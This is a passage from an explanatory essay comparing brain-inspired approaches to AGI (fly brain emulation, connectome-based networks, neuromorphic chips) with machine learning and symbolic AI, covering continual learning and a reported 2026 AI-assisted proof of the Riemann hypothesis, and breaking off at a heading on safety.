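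Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu heads engineering, combined these models with a virtual body. In March 2026 it released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon first claimed to have connected a complete fly brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a body. Millions of people saw the posts, and some took them to mean that Eon had uploaded a fly.

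Eon Systems' later technical account was much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few output neurons and moves the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon uses a handful of them, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and the team set by hand how strongly these affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the leg movements. The visual model's activity, which Eon calls "decorative", hardly influences the behaviour.

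The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model in the video works as a switch for ready-made routines. It argued that a body already programmed to walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour. The foundation would test an emulation by comparing its internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task.

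Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how serious this problem is by giving a virtual fly a worm's brain. They fed signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, using recordings of real flies as the target. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has in total. All the learning happened in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

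This experiment doesn't show that Eon's brain model is wrong. Eon used output neurons whose roles biologists had already studied, and the feeding and grooming circuits had worked in simulation before they were connected to a body. But lifelike walking is not evidence that the model is right. Shiu more or less accepted this when he told The Transmitter that it was fair to say Eon's fly was not a full copy.

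Some of what Eon left out lies outside the brain. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in Nature in June 2026, suggests that local circuits throughout the body share control of behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If so, a model that simulates the brain but replaces the nerve cord with an engineered walking controller will miss part of how a fly controls its legs.

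The most successful models of the mouse brain are digital twins, which are artificial networks trained to predict recorded brain activity rather than built from wiring. In 2025 researchers connected with MICrONS published a twin of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings from mice watching films. It could predict responses to new films and to kinds of images that weren't in its training data, such as patterns of moving dots, and it needed only a little extra data to fit a new mouse. It could also predict some features of a neuron's anatomy from its responses alone. Scientists can use such twins to try out experiments cheaply, and some hope to use them to make artificial vision more robust. But the twin is itself a deep network that nobody fully understands, and engineers can't learn from it how the mouse's cortex learned to see.

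### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works if researchers had a perfect map of it, a perfect simulation and simultaneous recordings of every part. They used the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which served as the chip's "behaviours". It covered ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

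Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this the methods would recover.

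They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm to group the transistors in one region by their pattern of connections, as neuroscientists do to find types of neuron. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not come close to explaining what the region computes.

Then they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 200 for two of them. The remaining 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that happen to matter for starting one game and not another, but a careless researcher could have concluded that one of them was dedicated to Donkey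 Kong.

Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as the brightness of a spot of light. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a pulse and compared these pulses with the brightness of the latest pixel. Some transistors' pulses were strongly associated with particular brightness levels, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed as examples was directly connected with the pixel's brightness.

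Methods that looked at many transistors together did slightly better. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real influences. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed an obvious influence when the chip was running the game Pitfall. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them hardly helps explain how the chip processes information.

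The methods failed largely because each game uses many operations at once, and the same adder can serve all of them. Knowing that a transistor matters for Donkey Kong therefore reveals little about what the transistor does. The methods also examined single parts, correlations, or simple combinations of signals, but the explanation lies in a hierarchy of modules, which none of the methods was designed to find.

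Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the three who proposed the dopamine theory in 1996, called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that a chip keeps its software separate from its hardware, whereas a brain stores what it learns in its own connections. A brain also has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. These differences are real, but the spare circuits should make the effects of damage harder to interpret. Zador was more sympathetic, saying that neuroscientists can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

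Brains are probably also harder to reverse-engineer than chips, because engineers design chips in modules that other engineers can understand, while evolution doesn't select for designs that are easy to understand. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* mentions a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a rewirable chip. The evolved circuit could tell two tones apart, but some of its essential parts had no wired path to the output. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules.

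Jonas and Kording thought that better experiments would have helped, especially if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Neuro4ML, a teaching site, suggests recording the chip only while a player moves left, to trace how that one input becomes movement on the screen. Better theory might help even more. Jonas and Kording wrote that anyone who had known the chip contains adders could have searched for them. Dopamine researchers had this kind of help from the equation for temporal-difference learning, without which their recordings would have been much harder to interpret.

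*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes a fairer test. Artificial networks learn, spread their information over many units and predict some brain activity quite well, and researchers can observe and alter every part of them. Such tests have already cast doubt on one favourite method, measuring how sharply individual units respond to particular things. In several studies, this sharpness mattered little for how well the network performed, and sharper responses sometimes went with worse performance.

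Lindsay also quotes a 2019 paper in which Kording and Timothy Lillicrap doubted that many current approaches to understanding brains could give neuroscientists what they want. Some researchers have concluded that neuroscience should describe the brain's architecture, learning rules and objectives instead of looking for a compact explanation of the finished network. Byrnes's builder needs those three things. The 6502 doesn't learn, so the test can't show how hard it would be to find a learning rule. The test does suggest that collecting more data with the same methods won't be enough.

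### Looking for the algorithm itself

A few organisations are trying to find the brain's learning algorithm and use it. The best funded is Flourish, a New York startup that raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relies on an earlier report in Wired. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who led the development of Internet Explorer, founded Flourish with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. The company is building a laboratory with electron microscopes and plans to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be repeating units of the cortex. It hopes for a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a model that keeps learning on consumer devices before then.

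Flourish's main selling point is low energy use. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports a target of 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. As of June 2026, the company had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions.

Some coverage implies that Flourish's scientists already have evidence for their approach. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, says that co-founder Joshua Vogelstein helped write a paper showing that a fruit fly's neural network is about ten times more efficient than a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs. The paper appears to be *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), and its tenfold figure does not measure energy use.

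Yu and colleagues built a system around the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept the connection strengths fixed and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. After training on 10,000 chess games, the system solved about 60% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly ten times the rate of transformers with the same amount of training. The result concerns how much data the system needed.

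Even as a result about data, the comparison is uneven, because the part that feeds positions into the fly network marks legal moves and captures, while the transformers had to learn the rules from examples. The fly network's advantage may come mostly from this help. Its trainable parts also contain about 233,000 adjustable numbers, more than three times the number of fly connections. A second version reached 91.7%, but it used a conventional chess search that looked six moves ahead, and the transformers didn't search.

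The image tests are a better guide to what the fly's wiring contributes, because Yu and colleagues compared the fly network with one that had fixed random connections in the middle. The fly network scored 98% on handwritten digits, and the random one scored 97%. On small photographs, the scores were 58% and 52%. These gains are small, and both photograph scores are far below what ordinary deep learning achieves.

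Other groups have asked more directly whether a fly's wiring is any better than random wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared them on detecting the direction of a moving edge. The fly's wiring had a much lower error after five training steps (0.514 against 0.698) when both networks started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring, but the difference almost disappeared when both started from scratch. The result is a useful warning about unfair comparisons, but Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, which is too few to tell how well either would eventually learn.

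Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained for much longer and got a different result. They used the male fly's connectome as a network of 166,700 units and trained the strength of each of its 25.6 million connections. For comparison, they made shuffled versions in which each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs but had its partners swapped at random. On additions not seen in training, with totals up to 100, the fly's wiring averaged 92.8% correct and the shuffled versions 67.9%. On a small language task, matching descriptions to the order of two touches on a fly's legs, the scores were 61.6% and 44.2%, where guessing would give about 17%. On another language test, the fly's wiring beat all 20 shuffled networks.

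This is the best evidence so far that evolved wiring helps with tasks that evolution never set. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports similar evidence for vision. The fly's wiring did well against randomised networks at recognising colours, shapes and numbers of objects. But it isn't clear what makes the wiring better. In the connectome Cho and colleagues used, about 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. If that accounts for the advantage, an engineer could build in two-way connections and ignore the rest of the map. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with shuffled networks that keep the two-way pairs. In any case, their network is not yet a useful invention, because it has 25 million trained connections and still makes mistakes when adding small numbers.

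The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, starts from a theory of the brain instead of a map. Hawkins thinks that each cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it is sensing, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. The project's open-source system, Monty, does this with a few software modules in place of columns. In tests on 77 household objects, published in 2025, Monty recognised the objects and worked out their orientation, and it learned quickly with much less computation than a deep network. This is real progress in turning a brain theory into working code, but recognising objects is only a small part of intelligence, and Monty's success can't confirm that columns in the cortex work the same way.

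The Astera Institute, a private foundation that supports Byrnes's work, combines neuroscience with AGI research. Its programme is closer to basic research than product development, so no benchmark can compare it with Monty or an LLM.

### Chips that send pulses

Neuromorphic chips, which Mead's students began building in the 1980s, are a more mature technology, but they solve a different problem, how to compute with less energy. Many of them use a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Each circuit on the chip keeps a voltage for its artificial neurons and does work mainly when a pulse arrives. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy moving numbers to and from a separate memory, whereas a neuromorphic chip stores the connection strengths next to the circuits that use them. A neuron that receives no pulses uses very little energy, so the chip saves the most when most neurons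 are silent most of the time.

Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, can simulate up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses with 1,152 chips, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 such machines and nearly 200 kilowatts. In Arm's *Building a brain with 10 million CPUs*, Steve Furber of Manchester and Christian Mayr of Dresden discuss SpiNNaker2, which uses very large numbers of small conventional processors that exchange pulses as short messages. Its neurons exist only in software, so researchers can change how they behave.

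Measured savings on useful tasks tend to be smaller than the comparison with the brain suggests. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model to run on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, the type used in Hala Point. The model produced text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small graphics processor and used about half the energy. Such savings could matter a great deal for phones and robots. But the program was still a language model trained on text.

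Someone still has to decide what the connection strengths should be, or which rule should change them, because no chip supplies that. An AGI also doesn't need to be as efficient as a brain. A machine using a thousand times a human brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2.40 an hour, much less than most skilled workers earn. Flourish seems to accept the main point, since The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that it is designing new architectures, not new chips.

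### What an engineer could use now

The ideas from the brain that engineers have successfully reused mostly predate all of these projects. One is temporal-difference learning, although engineers had it first. Another comes from recordings of the cat's visual cortex around 1960, which revealed "simple" cells that respond to an edge in a particular place and "complex" cells that respond to it over a wider area. Lindsay explains that the layers of a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, imitate these two kinds of cell. People could state both ideas in a few lines and build them without copying any particular animal's neurons.

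By that standard, a complete map is only a starting point. Researchers have mapped a fly's whole nervous system and can simulate enough of it to predict how some signals about taste, touch and motion spread, but they can't yet write down a short set of rules that would give a machine a fly's abilities. In the mouse, they have mapped a tiny part of the cortex and can predict activity in the visual areas well, but they don't have the rules by which the animal learned.

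Recent work on the elephantnose fish comes closer to what a builder needs. The fish senses its surroundings with electric pulses, and part of its hindbrain learns to predict the signals its own pulses cause, so that the fish can ignore them. A team led by Columbia University published a connectome of this circuit in September 2026 and combined it with other data to explain how the learning works. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped make the map, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks a builder could probably leave out. Nobody has a comparable account of learning in the cortex, and a connectome alone can't provide one, because it records the connections at one moment, not how experience changed them.

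## How does it compare with machine learning and symbolic AI as a way to reach AGI?

The three routes to AGI differ mainly in where a system's abilities come from. In symbolic AI, programmers write the knowledge down as explicit rules. In machine learning, a general training method extracts it from large amounts of data, using a lot of computing power. Neuromorphic AGI would also learn from experience, but with a learning procedure taken from the brain. Nobody can yet write down how the cortex learns, and developers built today's leading AI systems without needing to know.

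MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, took the symbolic route. Researchers at Stanford asked doctors how they identify bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the weakness of this method is that it leaves out any expertise the doctors can't put into words. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, comes from machine learning, so nobody had to write it rules about infections. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted text well, and further training taught it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The brain route has produced nothing of comparable ability. Its nearest working example is Monty, an object recogniser based on Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex.

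### One card game, three ways

In a simple card game, two players each hold five cards numbered from 1 to 10. In every round, both players secretly choose a card and reveal them together. The higher card wins, except that a 1 beats a 10. Late in one game, Anna holds a 10 and a 4, and Ben holds a 1 and a 7. Anna wins both rounds if her 10 meets Ben's 7, because her 4 then beats his 1, but she loses both if her 10 meets his 1, because his 7 then beats her 4.

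A symbolic programmer can write the rules in a few lines, but must also supply the strategy. With a little game theory, the programmer can work out that Anna should choose between her two cards at random, since Ben could exploit any predictable choice. The program then plays this ending well without practice, and anyone can read why it made a move. But if Ben always saves his 1 for last, the program won't detect the pattern unless someone has written a rule for it. If the players decide that a 2 should beat a 10 as well, someone has to edit the code.

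Machine learning offers two ways to play. A reinforcement learner would start with random moves, play against itself many thousands of times, and shift its weights towards the choices that won. An LLM can read the rules in its instructions and play sensibly from the first hand, because its training text included a great deal about card games. It may even spot Ben's habit from the record of earlier rounds. But its weights don't change while it plays, so what it learns about Ben exists only in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, and the next conversation starts without it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

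A person hears the rules once, loses a 10 to a 1 a couple of times, and starts to feel uneasy about playing the 10. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the thought of playing it now has a worse valence. A week later, the person still remembers the game and Ben's habit. A neuromorphic program would have the same kind of learning loop and some counterpart of the drives that make a person want to win, and it would learn the game the same way, without anyone having to write a strategy or collect a million games.

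Byrnes thinks one AGI design could learn nearly any job, without a separate research project for each new use. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that there are 8 billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that a copy who wants to do industrial design can figure it out. Someone who sits down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better within hours.

### Results so far

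Machine learning is far ahead on results. AI systems have solved hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, and LLMs were central to that work.

Purely symbolic AI is now a minority interest, but it can do more than its reputation suggests. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a system with no neural network that attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed and has to work out the rule. The system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, trying variations as evolution does and using hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest where to look. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor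 time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. That is roughly level with the third-best score in the 2025 contest, though the contest used different, private puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, the system reached 31.53%, more than either managed alone, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

Symbolic systems are also considered the easiest to understand, which is true of those with a few hundred rules. MYCIN's makers, for example, could read every line of it. The makers of an LLM know how it was trained but not what most of its weights do, and the makers of a neuromorphic system would be in a similar position.

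### How much practice, and how much electricity

The usual argument for copying the brain is that people learn from so little data. A child hears under 100 million words by the age of 13, according to BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

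Driving gives a similar figure. A learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. If the learner averages 30 miles an hour, they cover 1,500 miles, and Waymo's real-world total is over 130,000 times that.

Both comparisons overstate the brain's advantage. The learner driver has already spent about sixteen years watching things move and bumping into them, and Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars have driven since they became good enough to carry passengers. The child sees and touches what the words refer to, and the LLM ends up knowing far more than a thirteen-year-old. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better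 at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world".

Even if these objections shrink the gap a hundredfold, a factor of a thousand remains. Whether copying the brain's learning algorithm would close it depends on whether Byrnes or Zador is right. The algorithm must be very efficient if the cortex learns from scratch, but copying it alone would close less of the gap if evolution supplied much of the head start.

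Machine learning needs much more data than people do, which matters more in some fields than in others. The internet supplied trillions of words of text, but there is no comparable record of what people see and do while they cook or fold laundry, so companies now pay people to film their chores with cameras strapped to their foreheads. A system that learned like a person would need much less of this footage.

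Energy comparisons often mix up the energy used to train a system with the energy used to run it. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of processor time to train, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That is up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, about 6,000 times the brain's total. But Meta had to train the model only once, and anyone can copy the finished weights, whereas each new person takes another 20 years to raise. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy comes to about 0.2 kilowatt-hours each.

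The brain has no clear energy advantage over a trained model on short tasks. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds, and many people would need longer than that to write the answer. An agent that works for days, or a large number of agents, uses much more energy. But a brain-like learning algorithm would probably save the most energy in training.

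### Learning after training

Byrnes thinks a deeper problem with LLMs is that they can't really go on learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives one of his arguments. Suppose a reinforcement learner plays the card game for years and changes its weights after every round. Engineers train a transformer to copy its moves, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the original does, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary activity inside a fixed network, which Byrnes thinks is impossible.

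In the discussion under that post he gives a thought experiment. Train an LLM on text from which someone has removed all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it to solve hard problems that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, for a reason that has to do with how transformers work:

1. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each building on the one before, and at the end of the pass produces one token.
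2. The concepts in the textbook also build on one another. To understand eigenvectors one must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices.
3. Within one pass, the number of layers limits how many such steps the network can take.
4. The next pass starts again at the first layer with the same weights. Notes that the model has written to itself are just more text, as unintelligible to it as the textbook was.

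A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed, and the books and her own notes would make sense to her.

One commenter replied that the notes could help more than Byrnes thinks. When a model writes a token, it feeds the result of a complete pass back into its first layer, so it could work out one idea, write a summary suited to its own early layers, and build on that. Reinforcement learning could reward summaries that prove useful later. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good summaries. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this, but added that a model may not need to master a whole new branch of mathematics to automate AI research, because its training already covered the fields that matter.

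Byrnes has found a real limitation, but his argument doesn't establish how severe it is, and he acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. For the card game, one line of notes about Ben is enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good memory notes and a long context can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. Changing the weights of a model in use tends to cause what engineers call catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented one attempt to get round this, a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to an LLM's weights, without the usual slow retraining. Byrnes doesn't count that as real continual learning. He allows that a program that kept collecting data and retraining the model might work, but says the ability would then come from the retraining program and not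 from imitating people.

### Will language models stop short?

Byrnes argues more broadly in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human cortex has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. He says companies make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering. As a test, he proposes that an AI write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this without anyone outside the group assigning the tasks and keeping the project on track. He expects that LLMs never will, whatever training or software their makers add.

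He doesn't defend this expectation there. In his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he explains that if he is right about what LLMs are missing, saying so in public could help someone build it. One can respect that decision, but it leaves outsiders with little to evaluate beyond the argument about continual learning. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". LLMs might keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter more, just as chess engines get better every year without becoming able to run the world.

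Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling up LLMs won't be enough for human-level AI. He thinks a system needs a model of how the world behaves, learned from sights and sounds as well as words. Evidence on whether text predictors form such models by themselves is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity contained impossible streets.

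The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples and need explicit symbols to reason with. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes open from closed problems in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026). He accepts that computers can discover things people never could when a problem has fixed rules or clean data. But science also requires people to agree on what counts as data, and he thinks an AI outside their community can't take part.

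### What the Riemann proof tested

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 he replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, despite the long-standing promise of a million-dollar prize and eternal fame. Perhaps billions of dollars would have produced a proof, he wrote, but not necessarily. He added that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

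On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

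Half of Byrnes's analogy still holds after the proof, because a problem can have a solution even if nobody finds it for 167 years. But this one was solved soon after companies applied powerful AI to it. If intelligence has a simple core, that might also be found soon after companies use powerful AI to look for it.

The result also counts against confident statements about what LLMs will never do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said thirty-five days before the announcement that proving the hypothesis would need something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names Marcus among the commentators who were surprised.

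Byrnes had made a more specific claim, that LLMs are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. How the proof bears on this is less clear. In March, Tao said that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. A new connection between old ideas would fit Byrnes's claim, while a new type of mathematics would count against it. Alpöge's account includes some of each. He had a toy problem that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and he worked out which setting in number theory corresponded to it. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including one to chain an established construction, the theta lift, about √X times, where X is how far along the number line the argument reaches.

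The timing also poses a problem for the linear algebra argument. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. If nobody retrained Claude in those six weeks, it was building on mathematics that wasn't in its training data. But Claude had extensive knowledge of the surrounding field, so its task was much easier than that of Byrnes's imagined model, which has no knowledge of matrices.

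Mathematicians may be able to settle how new the ideas are once they can read the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to over 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. The Lean version also shows that symbolic systems aren't necessarily easy to understand. Every line follows explicit rules, but a person can't take in all 17 million lines.

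The proof is much weaker evidence about the billion-dollar company. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and find out which ones work. A company's results come slowly and are often ambiguous, and it can't fail thousands of times to learn what works. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds the proof alarming, says it should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Running a company for years mostly can't be tested that way.

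Byrnes's test also rules out help, and people helped a good deal with the famous proofs of 2026. Alpöge chose the direction before Claude overtook him. In September OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Its researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. In Byrnes's terms, those researchers were the angels. They may not have been needed, but a project that has them can't pass his test.

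Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws the opposite conclusion from the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he thinks AI has now passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every human field, and that elsewhere it lacks only knowledge of the particular field, context and know-how. He may be right about raw intelligence. But a new employee picks up context and know-how over months in a job, and the dispute about continual learning is over whether an LLM can do that. Josh Snider, who is much less worried about the proof than Yudkowsky, notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, which he considers a lucky accident because the companies were training for both.

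### Mixing the routes

Hardly anyone at the frontier follows only one route. LLM companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task such as writing a program or a proof, software checks the result, and a correct answer earns a reward. Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. It brings LLMs a little closer to the brain, although most of what they know still comes from text. The checking software is often symbolic. Lean, for example, is a system of explicit rules, so the Riemann proof needed both a neural network to find the argument and a symbolic system to confirm it. Marcus might approve of this combination, although the neural network did the part that people found hard.

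LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. His design, JEPA, compresses images into abstract summaries and predicts the next summary instead of the next image. Given video of someone playing the card game, it should predict that a card will turn over, without predicting the grain of the table. A second part would act, learn from the consequences and use the predictions to plan. A robot running a version built at Meta could move particular objects on command without having seen them before. But the field is young. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey also builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

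David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026, wants to build AI without human data. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. His earlier program AlphaZero (2017) learned chess without human data, starting with only the rules and playing against itself until it was better than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. But every chess game ends with a clear result, which is not true of most things people do. AlphaZero also needed millions of games, so learning from reward isn't enough by itself to match how little data a person needs.

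If LeCun or Silver found an algorithm that plans with a world model and learns from reward as efficiently as a person does, the result could be brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense, even if nobody involved had studied the brain.

The neurosymbolic companies, which combine LLMs with explicit symbols, are much smaller. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares an LLM to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million to combine LLMs with a graph of concepts that can grow while the system is in use. He thinks this will let the system produce truly new ideas. In its demonstration, the system proposed a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. This isn't evidence of a new kind of invention, because scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, and an ordinary LLM produced a similar-looking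 design when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem.

LLM agents might also find the brain's algorithm themselves, or another that works as well. Byrnes doubts it. He expects LLMs to help about as much as other research tools, such as search engines and software libraries, though he hardly minds who makes the discovery because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. LLMs' work in mathematics in 2026 makes his doubt less convincing. Agents could clearly test a new learning algorithm by running it and checking whether it learns more from less data, and they could try thousands of candidates without waiting for experiments on mouse brains. The main difficulty is that performance on small problems may be a poor predictor of performance on large ones, where each test is expensive.

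### What researchers expect

Around 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one. About two in five chose algorithms from computational neuroscience, roughly as many as chose artificial neural networks. The groups mostly agreed, except about whole brain emulation. It was selected by 46% of the participants at AGI conferences and by none of the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey predates the transformer.

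In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches, as the industry has been doing, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and some would probably answer differently now. The question also left open what else might be needed, so doubts about scaling don't imply support for reverse-engineering the brain.

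People who run the large laboratories are divided too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

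## Why has this been called the least safe route, and does the argument hold?

Bostrom compared the routes to AGI for safety in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he considered the neuromorphic route the most dangerous. Eth, who agrees with him about that, gives the reasoning in a few lines, and Bostrom explained part of it in his 2014 article for The Conversation. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

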